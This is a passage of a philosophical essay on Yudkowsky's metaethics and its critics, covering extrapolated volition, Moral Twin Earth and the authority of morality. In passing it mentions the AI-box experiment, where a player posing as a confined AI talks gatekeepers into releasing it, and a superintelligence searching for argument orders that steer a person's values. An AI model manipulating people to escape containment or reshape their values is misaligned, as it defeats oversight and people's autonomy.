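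To show what is wrong with the AI, Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first tries to compute the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and the second tries to compute the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" If the first displays 7, it has made an error, but any number the second displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator. Someone who asks what they should do can decide wrongly, because they aren't trying to predict their own decision.

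He then imagines that the first calculator wants to build an AI to answer its question but can't read its own circuits, so it doesn't know exactly what the question is. The AI would have to work out the question by examining the circuits. Rewarding the AI for answering whatever the calculator asks would bring back the original problem, because the AI could rewire the calculator to ask something easier. Yudkowsky said he was still working on parts of this.

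Yudkowsky uses the murder pill to object to Ord's summary. The pill changes what a person wants without giving them any false beliefs, so a fully informed Yudkowsky who had taken it would attempt murder, and by Ord's formula he should. Yudkowsky instead says that "I should X" means that X answers a particular question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and continues for about a thousand more items.

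Ord's formula is closer to Yudkowsky's account than Yudkowsky suggests. If "I" in the formula always refers to the speaker as they actually are, not to the imagined person who has taken the pill, then murder is still wrong under the formula too. Yudkowsky's account also depends on what the actual speaker would conclude after hearing more facts and arguments.

### What Subhan and Obert each keep

Yudkowsky agrees with Subhan that morality has no source outside evolved minds. Nobody will find it written on a star, and a person who obeyed a light in the sky would still be deciding to obey it. This view also removes the coincidence that troubled Obert. If "right" refers to something human brains compute, and natural selection shaped those brains, it is no surprise that love and looking after children are right.

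Yudkowsky agrees with Obert that neither wanting to murder someone nor believing that it's right makes it right. In his view, moral judgments can be true or false, and a whole society can be wrong by the standards its own members would reach after hearing better arguments. He also rejects any general rule that people should obey their intuitions or do what evolution built them to do. He imagines a man who says that his disgust at interracial marriage is a moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies with an ordinary moral argument, that a marriage between consenting people hurts nobody. The man can use the rest of his moral sense to weigh this argument against his disgust, and reject the disgust.

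Subhan has to give up his opening claim that there is no morality distinct from what people want, because their wants can change while the function stays the same. Yudkowsky would agree that the function originally came from people's wants, but a standard need not refer to what it came from. The meter, for example, once came from a measurement of the Earth, but a table would not become longer if the Earth shrank.

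Obert has more to give up, because he can no longer say that the Space Cannibals have a bad axiom. On Yudkowsky's view their killing is wrong, but they need not have made any mistake, because they were never trying to work out what is right. Obert can still condemn them and try to stop them, but he can't expect better reasoning to make them agree with him. He also has to accept that if humans had evolved very differently, they would have used their moral words for something else, though this would not have made murder right.

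### The later restatements

Yudkowsky revised his explanation on 10 December 2012 in *By Which It May Be Judged*, mainly by describing rightness as logical rather than physical. He argues for this using Subhan's stone tablet. If morality were written on a tablet, someone could make it good to kill babies by carving new words on it, and the same goes for any other physical object. Since nobody can imagine a rearrangement of matter that would make killing babies good, he concludes that what is right must be a logical matter, like the product of two and three.

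Yudkowsky also uses fairness to separate three kinds of disagreement. People dividing a pie may share a standard but misapply it, or they may have the facts wrong, such as thinking there are two pies. Or they may use the word "fair" for different standards, in which case they want different things. The first two are errors that further argument could correct. He thinks people differ from the paperclip maximizer in the third way.

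Several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that his view sounded like rigid designation, the idea that a term refers to the same thing in every imagined situation. He disliked the comparison because he cared about fairness itself, not the word. But the comparison seems apt, because his reply to the murder pill depends on "right" still referring to the same thing in a world where he has changed.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thought Yudkowsky had got it "largely right" in *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), but objected to the claim that moral judgment is entirely logic. Logic needs axioms, and he thought Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed one, that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Pigliucci would justify that axiom by human biology, since he held that morality makes sense only for social animals with certain needs. A commenter answered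 that Yudkowsky could accept this as an explanation of why humans care about one logical function and not another. That would settle some of the disagreement, but not whether biology also justifies the axiom, as Pigliucci says. The pill example supports Yudkowsky on this point, because if new biology could justify new axioms, a drug that altered human nature thoroughly enough could make murder right.

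Yudkowsky later helped create Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the most exact version of the theory. For each person at a given moment, "right" refers to the fixed result that the person's way of deciding would reach with more knowledge, more time to consider arguments and better self-understanding. Only the actual person's way of deciding counts, so an imagined pill makes no difference. This is very nearly Ord's summary with "I" held fixed. The article adds a condition that *The Meaning of Right* lacked. The extrapolation has to exclude things that might change a person's mind without being good arguments, such as a rotating pattern that disrupts the brain, and it has to do so by standards the person would endorse.

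Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues for keeping the word "right" after learning that no basic physical property corresponds to it. Imagine people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that warmth doesn't exist and despair, or they could conclude that warmth is made of moving particles and go on valuing it. The article recommends the second response to people who still care about warmth and are confused by what they have learned. It concedes that someone who had completely stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent, which means that a convinced nihilist about morality isn't being inconsistent either.

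According to Arbital, Yudkowsky's view preserves moral realism, while LessWrong classes him as a non-realist who thinks moral sentences are true or false. Both describe his view as close to that of the philosopher Frank Jackson, who holds that moral words refer to whatever natural properties fit a mature version of common moral opinion.

The theory reappears in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains a dialogue between two birds whose species finds it deeply correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. One bird explains that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question they are "born to ask". Aliens who don't care about the number of stones are not disagreeing with the birds, just as aliens without a sense of humor don't prove that no joke is funny. A sufficiently intelligent machine could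 work out which nests are correct, or get full marks in an ethics exam, and still build nothing but tiny titanium cubes.

This is Yudkowsky's 2008 position with a different emphasis. In 2012 he insisted that maximizing paperclips really is arbitrary, and that a machine which rejected human values would be making a different judgment, expressed by a different word. In the supplement, people can call the AI's goal arbitrary, and the AI can call theirs "arbitrary" in return. The two statements are compatible, since the AI could be using the word by its own standards, but the later one sounds much more like Subhan.

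## Objections to the fixed computation, and the replies

### Relativism by another name

If people and a machine can each truthfully call the other's goals arbitrary, Yudkowsky's view starts to look like relativism. Allan Crossman raised this objection in a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation* in August 2008. He accepted that there is a fact about whether an action is good according to the "blob of a computation" that a particular person cares about. But he saw no way to show that one blob is more correct than another, except by the blobs' own standards. He added that this didn't make the view wrong, since some very ethical people have been relativists.

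One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he was willing to call a paperclip maximizer an abomination, and that a relativist would surely say people share too little with such a machine to judge it. That is true only of relativists who judge an act by the standards of whoever performs it, since by its own standards the machine does nothing wrong. A relativist who thinks a moral claim is true or false by the standards of whoever makes it can condemn the machine as harshly as anyone.

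A better defense compares "right" with "green". Something is green, roughly, if the light it reflects falls mostly between 520 and 570 nanometers. People have a word for this range because of the cells in their eyes, and creatures that saw ultraviolet light would probably have words for other ranges. But a tyrannosaur's skin was either green or not, long before anyone had the word. Similarly, evolution may explain why people have a word for whatever promotes happiness and freedom, but that wouldn't make happiness good only relative to people.

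The comparison works as long as everyone uses the word for the same thing. One LessWrong reader said he applies "blonde" to different people than his friends do, so he and a friend can argue about someone's hair while both are right by their own definitions. He thought most listeners would best understand this as "blonde" having no objective definition.

In a LessWrong comment from early 2011, the philosopher Richard Chappell read Yudkowsky's "right" as a rigid designator. Suppose that a speaker's deepest values, suitably idealized, are X, Y and Z. Then "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z". The speaker's values determine what the word refers to, but the fact that the speaker holds them is not part of what it means. Murder would therefore be wrong even if Chappell had a serial killer's desires. If he then said "murder is right", he would be speaking truly, but in a slightly different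 language.

Whether this counts as realism depends on whether one considers the wrongness of murder or the reference of the word "wrong". The wrongness of murder seems to pass the realist's test in *Morality is Objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, because no change in what anyone thinks or feels would alter it. What "wrong" refers to does depend on its speakers. That alone doesn't rule out realism, since what "arm" refers to also depends on English speakers, and arms are real. But the comparison is imperfect, because people's wants don't determine what "arm" refers to.

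Chappell objected that if my values determine what "right" refers to, I can know without any moral inquiry that my deepest values are right, whatever they turn out to be, just as I can know without measuring that the metal bar that defined the meter was a meter long. Defenders replied that people often misjudge what their deepest values are. They do, but Chappell's point was that even someone who had discovered their deepest values could still wonder whether those were the right ones to have, and the question would seem sensible.

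Another defender said that nothing more objective is available, because information about morality exists only in minds like ours. Chappell replied that, if so, one should be an error theorist. Yudkowsky and the error theorist disagree partly about words, since they could agree on every fact about brains and paperclip maximizers. They differ over whether ordinary moral talk presupposes a standard above all minds. Crossman was right that Yudkowsky has no such standard, but Yudkowsky never claimed to have one.

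### Whether people with different standards disagree

Philosophers have often used moral disagreement as evidence against realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that some people call good what others call bad and concluded that nothing is either by nature. Yudkowsky has the opposite difficulty of explaining how people with different standards can disagree at all. Chappell put this to him in August 2008. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means that Bob's morality prohibits abortion, Sally could agree with him and still say abortion isn't wrong.

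The best-known argument of this kind is Moral Twin Earth, which the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced in the early 1990s. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. The inhabitants call it "water". When a visitor from Earth says that water is H2O and a local denies it, most people think the two are talking about different liquids and aren't contradicting each other.

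Horgan and Timmons wanted to show that moral words don't work like this. They were arguing against Richard Boyd, a realist who held that moral words refer to whatever natural properties causally regulate their use. Chappell explains in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) that we can suppose the property of maximizing happiness regulates what people on Earth praise. Moral Twin Earth is very similar, except that conformity to Kant's categorical imperative regulates what people praise there. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which its people call an option good if they can will it as a universal law, and resent anyone who does something they can't will as one.

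Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. People on Earth say that pushing him is right, and their twins say it is wrong. On Boyd's theory, both claims could be true because they could be about different properties. Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that the two groups mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about what is right. The same case applies to Yudkowsky's view if the two groups would keep their standards after hearing every fact and argument.

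Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that these intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. An intuition about an imaginary planet is weak support for a theory, but this one does fit how people translate. In 1952 the British philosopher R. M. Hare described a missionary who lands among cannibals and learns their word for "good", which they apply to people who collect scalps. As long as they use the word to commend things, the missionary concludes that they have terrible moral views, not that he has mistranslated it.

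Yudkowsky replied to Chappell on 10 August 2008 that Bob can be mistaken by his own standards when he says that abortion is wrong, because he doesn't have direct access to what his own morality prohibits. Yudkowsky described that morality as a compact specification that may take a great deal of work to unfold into judgments. He compared it to a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, that has only six states and two symbols but writes more than 10^1439 1s before it stops. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he may be confused about consciousness, and so about what makes something a person. His religious upbringing may also be influencing him even though he no longer considers it a good reason for anything.

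That explains how people can be in error. To disagree, Bob and Sally must also be asking the same question, and Yudkowsky thought they should presume they are. Each expects that most people would agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. At least one of them has answered the question incorrectly, unless they are asking different questions, in which case both are mistaken in thinking they mean the same thing by "wrong". Yudkowsky thought it extreme to tell another human being that there was nothing to argue about. Even a psychopath shares a moral framework with other people if he would take a pill to stop being a psychopath once he was fully informed.

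Yudkowsky based this presumption on an argument from genetics he had made earlier that summer. A complex organ needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If an organ needed six genes and each occurred independently in a tenth of the population, only one person in a million would have all six. Natural selection therefore can't build complex machinery out of rare genes, so the complex machinery humans have must be nearly universal. He inferred that people everywhere have the same basic emotions and the same equipment for moral thought.

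The argument better supports the claim that people share the same moral capacities than the claim that they reach the same moral conclusions. Healthy children everywhere can learn a language, but they grow up speaking different ones. The reader who misused "blonde" also thought that anger was in general deeply blameworthy, while many of his friends blamed people who failed to get angry at outrages. As far as he could tell, no fact or argument would settle the disagreement. He still had plenty to discuss with them, because people can disagree about one component of morality and share several hundred others.

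Yudkowsky can therefore explain most of the moral arguments people have. But he can't give Horgan and Timmons what they want for the two planets, because he has to say that, after full reflection, the two groups no longer hold contradictory beliefs. The groups would still be in conflict, since if a member of each stood on the bridge, only one could get their way. Chappell accepted that Yudkowsky could allow for conflicting wants, but thought a theory of morality should also allow for conflicting judgments.

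### Toby Ord's questions about extrapolation

The theory also requires the fixed question to have an answer. In his exchange with Yudkowsky under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Toby Ord tried to make this precise by proposing that for each person P there is a question, Q_P, and that when P says "I should X", it means that X answers Q_P. Where does Q_P come from? If P's preferences later change, did "I should" mean something different before the change, or was P wrong at one of the two times?

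Yudkowsky said that Ord's question could mean several things. If it is about what caused P to have Q_P, the answer is evolution and culture. If it is about how an AI could learn Q_P, the answer is by examining P's brain. If it is about what justifies Q_P, P can only answer by appealing to Q_P itself. Yudkowsky treated Q_P as a starting state that includes rules for its own revision. He called the result of making those revisions in some specified way EV_Q_P, for "extrapolated volition". A change that follows from Q_P is moral progress. If an AI rewrites P's brain against P's will, that is harm, not progress, as with the murder pill.

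Ord wanted a definite case, so he invented Mary, who values only her own pleasure. If she heard certain arguments, she would come to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would ever change her values. Suppose that playing loud music tonight would give Mary 3 units of pleasure and reduce her neighbors' pleasure by 5. She should play it according to her present values, but not according to the values she would reach, because total pleasure would fall by 2.

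Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes both Mary's present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change that concern. On his view, the ordinary word "should", made precise, refers to EV_Q_Mary, which "may well" be the sum of pleasure, so Mary shouldn't play the music. But Ord had already pointed out that his own summary, which Yudkowsky rejected, also gave the sum of pleasure as the answer for Mary.

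Ord also asked whether it matters if Mary strongly opposes any change to her values. Yudkowsky replied that a religious fundamentalist may value never changing. Yudkowsky would still say that responding to factual arguments is always valid, but he admitted that this was his own moral judgment. So if Mary rejects that judgment, the music is wrong by Yudkowsky's standards but not clearly wrong by hers.

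Next, Ord imagined a person whose values pass through three stages. The first stage approves of the second and the second approves of the third, but the first doesn't approve of the third. Ord asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?" Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress", and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization. He seems right about the Greeks, but a long series of small changes, each acceptable to the person about to undergo it, could also end in approval of murder. Yudkowsky needs to explain why the Greeks' descendants improved while this person got worse, because approval at each step doesn't distinguish the two cases.

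The order of arguments raises a further problem. Suppose argument A convinces Mary only if she hasn't yet accepted B, and B convinces her only if she hasn't yet accepted A. Even if she hears both, her final values will depend on which she hears first. Yudkowsky conceded that people may be like this, since they don't start out very coherent and different orders might lead them to different stable sets of values. Someone has to choose how to extrapolate, and he agreed that others could challenge this choice on moral grounds. He also saw that he couldn't define EV_Q_P as whatever EV_Q_P would approve of, since a computer following that definition would either run forever or accept any answer. These concessions bring him close to a possibility Paul Gowder had raised a month earlier, that ideal reasoners might not converge.

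A commenter observed that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that changed his mind purely by telling him new facts. He agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, and said he would trust others to give him drugs. Another commenter recalled an experiment in which Yudkowsky had played an AI confined to a box. Two people were sure they would never let him out, but he persuaded both to do so, which raises the question of whether they had learned something or he had manipulated them.

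Yudkowsky thought that people who help one another by sharing true facts needn't worry much about the order in which they share them. But a superintelligence could search an enormous number of orders for one that led someone to the values it wanted, so he proposed following every order and seeing how far the results agree. If Mary came to oppose cruelty in every order but loud music in only half of them, her extrapolated values would be definite about cruelty and indefinite about music.

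This is a sensible answer to the problem of order, but the results depend on which changes one allows. A commenter asked whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument, and whether being dead is a coherent outcome, since everyone ends up dead if nobody intervenes.

Some indeterminacy may be harmless. Mathematicians can't write down a list of axioms that settles every question about the whole numbers, but few conclude that there are no facts about numbers. When a LessWrong reader used this comparison to defend moral facts, another replied that almost everyone accepts the same basic axioms for arithmetic, whereas people disagree about where morality starts. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on metaethics at LessWrong, made a similar point against Yudkowsky's claim that morality is logical, arguing that people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments and have nothing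 like a proof that would end the matter. Pigliucci found this weak, because people also dispute vaccines and climate change, where there are plainly facts. But researchers can at least say what evidence would settle a dispute about a vaccine. Extrapolation would probably give firm answers about murder and slavery, and none about some of the questions that divide moral philosophers.

### Whether anyone has a reason to care

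Even if "right" refers to something definite, a paperclip maximizer could learn exactly what it is and go on making paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds views like Yudkowsky's plausible, worries that they leave out the authority of morality. He imagines a person and a paperclip maximizer arriving at an empty planet. The person wants to build a utopia there, the machine wants to make paperclips, and neither will compromise. The person can say that "good" refers rigidly to things like joy and love, so that joy would be good even if people valued paperclips. But the machine's word can refer just as rigidly to paperclips. To someone who hasn't taken a side, the conflict looks no different from one between a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer.

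Carlsmith also imagines some bored men beating a homeless man in an alley for fun, and a passer-by who tells them to stop. Carlsmith borrows a distinction between counsel and command from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who traces it to Hobbes. If you tell a man that he would prefer not to be standing on your toe, you are giving him counsel. If you tell him to get off, you are giving a command that you have the authority to give. The passer-by is also giving a command, rather than advising the men that they would regret the beating if they thought about it more. A friend who refuses chemotherapy may be making a terrible mistake by his own standards, but that doesn't by itself entitle anyone to order him to have it.

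Realists have this problem too, as Carlsmith points out. Suppose the universe contained a list of true values, with pleasure as the only item. The passer-by could then tell the men that they were failing to maximize pleasure, but this would still be advice. Nobody has yet explained why the list would give one person the standing to command another.

Chappell thought that a mind could be unreasonable in what it ultimately wants, even if it had its facts right. A LessWrong reader tested this view with an imagined machine that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th. The machine would ignore anyone who told it that the omission was arbitrary, because listening wouldn't help it finish. Chappell replied that he meant "rational" in an ordinary sense that nobody can define in other terms, and that he couldn't help anyone who lacked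 the concept. He can criticize the machine in a way that Yudkowsky can't, but neither of them can give it a motive to change.

Pigliucci's appeal to human biology may explain why people care about fairness and not about paperclips, but human nature alone can't justify all the moral claims he makes. When a commenter mentioned that people's moral judgments shift with the smell of their surroundings, Pigliucci answered that they do but ought not to. Human nature produces both the judgments and the sensitivity to smells, so he needs some further standard to say that smells shouldn't affect the judgments.

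Carlsmith tries to ground authority in cooperation. Agents who want very different things have some reason to uphold norms that let each pursue its own aims without constant fighting. When the passer-by says "stop", he may be speaking for those norms and not only for himself. Carlsmith thinks this explains some of the authority, but it doesn't capture how he himself feels about the beating, which is closer to a sense that God is roaring in anger.

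Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, takes shared norms much further. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without communicating. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch then imagines members of every plausible civilization answering "Is stealing good or bad?", with each trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would say "bad". Any civilization needs some stable expectations about who controls its resources, so the case against stealing is short and easy for strangers to discover, while the case for it is long and contrived. The respondents can expect one another to notice this, which makes "bad" an even safer answer.

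One commenter connected the essay with the Space Cannibals. The cannibals could probably pass Critch's test, since they already keep oaths and buy contracts for vengeance. They could work out that strangers would settle on "killing is bad", and then go on killing humans. Critch allows for this by distinguishing between recognizing, endorsing and obeying a norm, and he says that the gap between "is" and "ought" remains. He can offer the cannibals only a practical reason to stop, which is that a species known for slaughter will find fewer partners.

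Several readers doubted that the reason reaches very far. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked why he should follow such norms instead of his own considered morality, and Critch replied that the norms were only one thing to take into account. Wei Dai noted that he routinely shuts down AI coding agents and takes back their resources. A civilization entirely of such agents, all loyal to one central intelligence, might approve of what Critch calls stealing, or never think of it as a moral question. Another reader proposed that everyone would agree it's good to exploit powerless beings. Critch disagreed because he thought anyone might become powerless one day and would then want protection, though he called this reason speculative.

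The homeless man in the alley is powerless and has nothing to offer the men beating him. The benefits of cooperation give them a reason to stop only if they think they may someday need the same protection, or if someone stronger is prepared to defend him.
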